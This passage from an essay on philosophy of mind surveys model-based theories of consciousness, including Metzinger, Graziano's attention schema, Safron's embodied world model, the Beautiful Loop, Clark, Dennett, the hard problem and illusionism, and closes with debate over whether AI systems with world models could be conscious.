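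Metzinger's theory is better at explaining why experiences seem to belong to someone. He describes a woman who lost control of her left hand after a stroke. It unbuttoned her gown, fought with her right hand and sometimes woke her by choking her, and she felt as if someone "from the moon" were controlling it. Metzinger suggests that her brain could no longer include the commands to the hand in its self-model, so the movements didn't seem to be her own actions. This is plausible, but she was still conscious of the hand and its movements, so the self-model seems to have affected whose actions they felt like, not whether she experienced them. Metzinger doesn't claim that his conditions are strictly necessary for consciousness.

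### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the important model is a model of attention. When someone attends to an apple, the brain's signals about the apple outcompete other signals and so have more influence on memory and action. Engineers often use a simplified model of a complicated system to control it, and the brain controls the arm partly by modelling the body. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain similarly controls attention by using a simplified model of it, which they call an *attention schema*.

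On this theory, the brain combines a model of the apple, a model of the self, and a model of the attention that links them. The model of attention leaves out neurons and competing signals because the brain doesn't need those details. It represents attention as something invisible, vaguely inside the head, that can take hold of an object and make action possible. A brain that relies on this model will conclude that it has a mysterious inner awareness of the apple. Graziano and Webb compare this model to colour, which is a simplified representation of the mixture of wavelengths an object reflects.

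This theory has the advantage of making a prediction. If awareness helps to control attention, people should still be able to attend to things they aren't aware of, but with less control. Graziano and Webb review many experiments in which attention and awareness don't occur together, and some of them suggest a loss of control over attention. This supports the idea that awareness is involved in managing attention. It is weaker evidence that awareness is a *model* of attention, since other theories could also give awareness a role in control.

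Very simple systems can have an attention schema. In earlier work by Wilterson and Graziano, artificial agents needed one to track and catch a ball in a noisy environment. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) reports that such an agent can also learn one if it has some spare computing resources. If an attention schema were enough for consciousness, a ball-catching program would be conscious. Graziano and Webb can reply that awareness also requires a self-model and a link between all three models. But requiring a self-model can be too strict, depending on what the model has to include. A contributor to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* points out that infants seem to have some sense of self before they could have a model of their own life story. A simple model of the body might be enough for them.

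If the theory is right about attention, it explains why people *believe* and *say* that they are aware. Someone who thinks that a toothache involves more than believing and saying things will feel that Graziano has left out the toothache. His supporters reply that this sense of something more is itself part of the brain's inaccurate description of attention. The Conscious Turing Machine, a theoretical model of a conscious computer by Lenore and Manuel Blum, relies on a similar idea. According to *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective*, none of its processors feels anything, but the machine as a whole feels conscious partly because its model of the world labels it as conscious. This raises the same question, because the model could label the machine as conscious even if it were not.

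### Safron's embodied world model

Adam Safron's integrated world modelling theory puts more conditions on the model. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, describe consciousness as what it feels like to be a working model of the world that belongs to an agent with a body. The model has to be coherent in space, time and cause, so that the strawberry has a position relative to the table, persists from one moment to the next, and rolls when pushed. The model must also be fast enough to guide the agent's actions and to update from their results.

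Safron and colleagues think that groups of neurons firing in synchrony each combine information from several senses into the most likely estimate of what is going on, and that a stream of these estimates is the stream of experience. They borrow from global workspace theory and integrated information theory but consider neither sufficient. In their view, a system could broadcast information widely, or integrate a huge amount of it, and still experience nothing if it had no coherent model grounded in a body.

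These conditions exclude the tide predictor and probably the ball-catching agent. They also allow for dreams, because the theory counts imagination as the same model running without input from the senses. But a dreamer's model isn't guiding action or learning from the results, so the theory must require only that the model *could* do these things, or once did. It is hard to see why an unused ability should make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing.

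The demand for a body is a reasonable guess, since all the clear examples of conscious creatures have bodies. But one could still ask whether a robot with a coherent and fast model of itself and its surroundings felt anything. Safron and colleagues suggest that the model generates the sights, sounds and bodily feelings that an embodied creature would expect, so there is no reason to think that the process goes on "in the dark". But the model generates patterns of activity that represent sights and feelings, which leaves open the original question of whether anyone has the feelings. Safron (2022) acknowledges that the theory does not quite solve this problem.

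### The Beautiful Loop

Ruben Laukkonen, Karl Friston and Shamil Chandaria proposed the Beautiful Loop Theory in 2025, building on predictive processing. In the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, Laukkonen cites Seth's remark that predictive processing is a theory *for* consciousness and not yet a theory *of* it. Predictive processing helps explain what people experience, but not why they experience some of the brain's predictions and not others.

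The new theory has three conditions. First, the brain must generate a unified model of reality. Second, possible interpretations of sensory input must compete to enter this model, and the ones that enter are those that the brain treats as most reliable and that fit with the rest of the model. Third, the model must feed back into the process that produces it, so that the model includes the fact that the system has a model of reality. *Awareness of being* calls the result *epistemic depth*, the degree to which a system models its own capacity for knowing.

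The feedback works through what the theory calls *hyper-modelling*. As a simplified example, suppose the brain expects a friend's voice to come from 10° to the left, but the signal from the ears indicates 30°. If the brain treats that signal as three times as reliable as its expectation, its estimate is (1 × 10 + 3 × 30) / 4 = 25°. An ordinary predictive system uses the weights 1 and 3 to calculate this estimate. A hyper-model also represents the weights themselves, across the whole system, and so tracks how the system arrives at its picture of the world.

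Laukkonen's main evidence for the loop is that communication between brain regions breaks down when people lose consciousness, both under anaesthetics such as propofol and in advanced meditators who can briefly make their experience stop. But global workspace theory also requires widespread communication, so these results don't show that the brain needs a model of its own model. Laukkonen says the loop is the hardest of the three conditions to test. The theory also rests partly on insights that he and his co-authors gained from meditating. He thinks it more honest to admit this, but his own experiments show that researchers can make false ideas feel like insights.

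Higher-order theories, on which a perception is conscious only if the person has a thought about it, face a related problem. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on theories of consciousness whose authors include Laukkonen and Seth, describes the dilemma. If the thought has to be conscious too, it needs another thought, and so on without end. If it doesn't, it's unclear how one unconscious state can make another conscious. A loop avoids the endless series because the model feeds back into itself. But if a model of a strawberry can exist without experience, presumably a model of both the strawberry and itself can too.

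Earlier theories in this tradition required less. Rorot (2021) reviewed them in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* and concluded that the minimum for consciousness seems to be a model with enough precision and complexity. Both may well be necessary, but they aren't enough to distinguish conscious models from others, since weather-forecasting programs are also precise and complex.

### Clark's bottom-level contents

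In *The Content Hypothesis*, the philosopher Thomas Clark argues that any system with limited resources needs some basic representations, which it uses to represent other things but doesn't represent any further. If it represented each of its representations with another, it would never be ready to act. Clark proposes that the simplest parts of experience, such as red, sweetness and pain, are the contents of these basic representations.

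If experience is a model made by the brain, that would explain several of its odd features. People can't describe red to someone who has never seen it, because the brain has no simpler terms for it. They can't doubt that they are experiencing red, because they have no further representation to check the experience against. They can't find redness by looking into a brain, any more than they can find a sentence's meaning by examining the ink. This is an attractive account of why colours and pains seem simple and private.

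Even a digital camera meets this condition, however. It stores a number for the brightness of each point and has no further representation of those numbers, but few people think it experiences brightness. Clark limits his proposal to self-maintaining systems roughly as complex as people, which excludes the camera but doesn't explain why complexity matters.

He also describes basic sensations as reliable indicators that are neither correct nor incorrect. That makes them like Helmholtz's signs, but if a representation has to be capable of being wrong, it is doubtful that these sensations are representations.

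Another problem for Clark's view is that the content of experience has no effects. On his view, nerve cells make a person pull a hand away from a hot stove, and the pain accompanies this without causing it. He accepts this because it fits the idea that every physical event has a physical cause. But then the painfulness of pain also plays no part in causing anyone to say that it hurts, or to write about consciousness. Clark quotes Egan's remark that no philosophical theory of perception explains why looking at a tomato is like this and not like looking at grass, or like nothing at all. He thinks his proposal removes the obligation to explain why red has its particular character, but it is harder to set aside the question of why looking at a tomato is like anything at all.

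### Whether the brain converts its signals back into colours

Philosophers and scientists who say that people experience an inner model often compare the brain to a television or a virtual-reality headset. The eyes, ears, skin and nose convert light, vibrations, pressure and chemicals into nerve impulses, which are much alike across the senses. Daniel Dennett argued that the brain does not then convert these impulses back into "subjective" colours and sounds for the person to enjoy, and that the comparison encourages people to think it does. If it did, the brain would need a third conversion to turn the colours and sounds back into impulses that could move the muscles.

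Dennett imagined showing a film to people from the Stone Age. If they looked closely at the strip of film, they would see little coloured pictures and understand roughly how it worked. A DVD would baffle them, because there are no colours or sounds on the disc, and they might insist that the colours had to be in there somewhere. Dennett thought that people who insist on an inner medium of colour and sound make the same mistake about the brain. A DVD player turns the code back into colours because someone is going to watch the screen. The brain has no audience, so it can use the code directly to recognise a strawberry, remember it and reach for it.

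The inside-view account can avoid this mistake by distinguishing brain activity from what it represents, since activity in the auditory cortex can represent a tune without sounding like one. Metzinger's theory also needs no inner observer. He calls the self an illusion that is "no one's illusion", since there is nobody inside the brain to be fooled.

A defender of the account has to say that having the experience just is having the model, with nothing further for anyone to look at. Otherwise, the account's claim that consciousness is what the model is like "from within" can easily suggest that the model produces a display which only its owner can see, and that would be a second conversion.

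Dennett's argument against an inner screen is convincing, but it doesn't show that nothing is left to explain. Someone can agree that the brain works entirely with nerve impulses and still ask why that work involves experience when a DVD player's apparently doesn't.

### The hard problem

Chalmers named this question the *hard problem* of consciousness. Scientists can explain how someone tells ripe strawberries from green ones by finding the mechanism that does it. Chalmers argued in 1995 that experience is different. Even after a full description of what a transparent self-model or a Beautiful Loop does, it would still make sense to ask why doing it feels like something. We can apparently imagine a creature that has the same model and feels nothing. If such a creature is possible, the model alone doesn't guarantee experience, and something else, perhaps a basic law of nature, must link the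 two.

This objection applies to every proposal above, including Blackmore's. Adding another condition to the model doesn't answer it, because the same question arises about the model with that condition. The weakest part of the argument is the step from what we can imagine to what is possible. People who knew no chemistry could easily imagine water without hydrogen, even though such water is impossible.

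Some physicalists, such as Papineau, use this point to reply that experiences *are* brain states. On this view, asking why a certain brain state gives rise to the experience of red makes no more sense than asking why H₂O gives rise to water, because in each case there is only one thing with two names. People find this hard to believe because they think about their own pain so differently from how they think about neurons.

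This is a good reply to Chalmers, but it supports the inside-view account less than it might seem to. Chemists accept that water is H₂O because this explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. With consciousness, it isn't clear which state to choose, because a healthy person who is awake has a unified world model, a self-model, probably some model of attention and plenty of feedback loops, all at once. Experience could be identical with any or none of these. Papineau himself thinks sensory experience doesn't essentially represent anything, so someone can accept the identity and reject the idea that consciousness is a model.

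Illusionists reply that experience, as Chalmers describes it, does not exist. They think science only has to explain why people seem to have private, indescribable inner feels. Graziano's theory is an example, since an inaccurate model of attention would lead a brain to report a non-physical awareness whether or not it had any. The best argument for illusionism starts from the fact that people's statements about consciousness have causes in the brain. If scientists could explain those statements completely without mentioning inner feels, people would make them even if inner feels did not exist, so their confidence would be poor evidence that inner feels are real.

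The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would still hurt. A traveller can seem to see a lake where there is only hot sand, but someone who seems to be in agony is in agony. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means that the brain represents the body as damaged in a way that makes the person wince, worry and say that it hurts, not that the person has another inner feeling. This is consistent, but many people will think it leaves out why they mind being in pain. It also changes the inside-view account considerably, because the model now only represents its owner as having an experience, whereas on the identity view there is something it is like to have the model.

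Researchers can make progress without settling this dispute. Chandaria and colleagues separate the hard problem from what they call the *mapping problem*, finding out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Dualists, illusionists and identity theorists can all work on it. The proposals about self-models, attention and loops make more sense as answers to this narrower question. The best tests are cases in which some of the proposed conditions are met and others aren't. Lucid dreams, for instance, suggest that experience doesn't require full transparency.

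### AI systems that model the world

The same disagreement affects what these theorists conclude about AI. Safron and colleagues think large language models are unlikely to be conscious without a rich physical or virtual body, and that their lack of feedback loops is a further obstacle, although a different kind of machine might be conscious. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi is more permissive. In 2026 he proved that agents that perform well on a wide enough range of tasks under uncertainty must have predictive models of their surroundings. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that such agents would be conscious, but says nobody has proved the step from world models to experience. Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, argues that training on human writing pushes AI systems towards the brain's solutions, and that further training may give them a stable self-model and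 an attention schema. He writes that "only simulations can be conscious", so strictly speaking neither brains nor computers are. Even so, he thinks most kinds of AI are clearly not conscious and that nobody knows whether the most advanced ones are.

Nayebi's proof makes it harder to deny that capable AI systems have world models, but the main disagreement has always been about whether a world model is enough for experience or whether a body, a self-model or a loop is also needed. The study of human brains hasn't settled this either. Chandaria and colleagues combined different theories with the evidence about current language models and got probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They present this range as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes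 that the leading theories and arguments do little to answer the question, and that we will have to decide how to treat AI systems before we know whether they are conscious.
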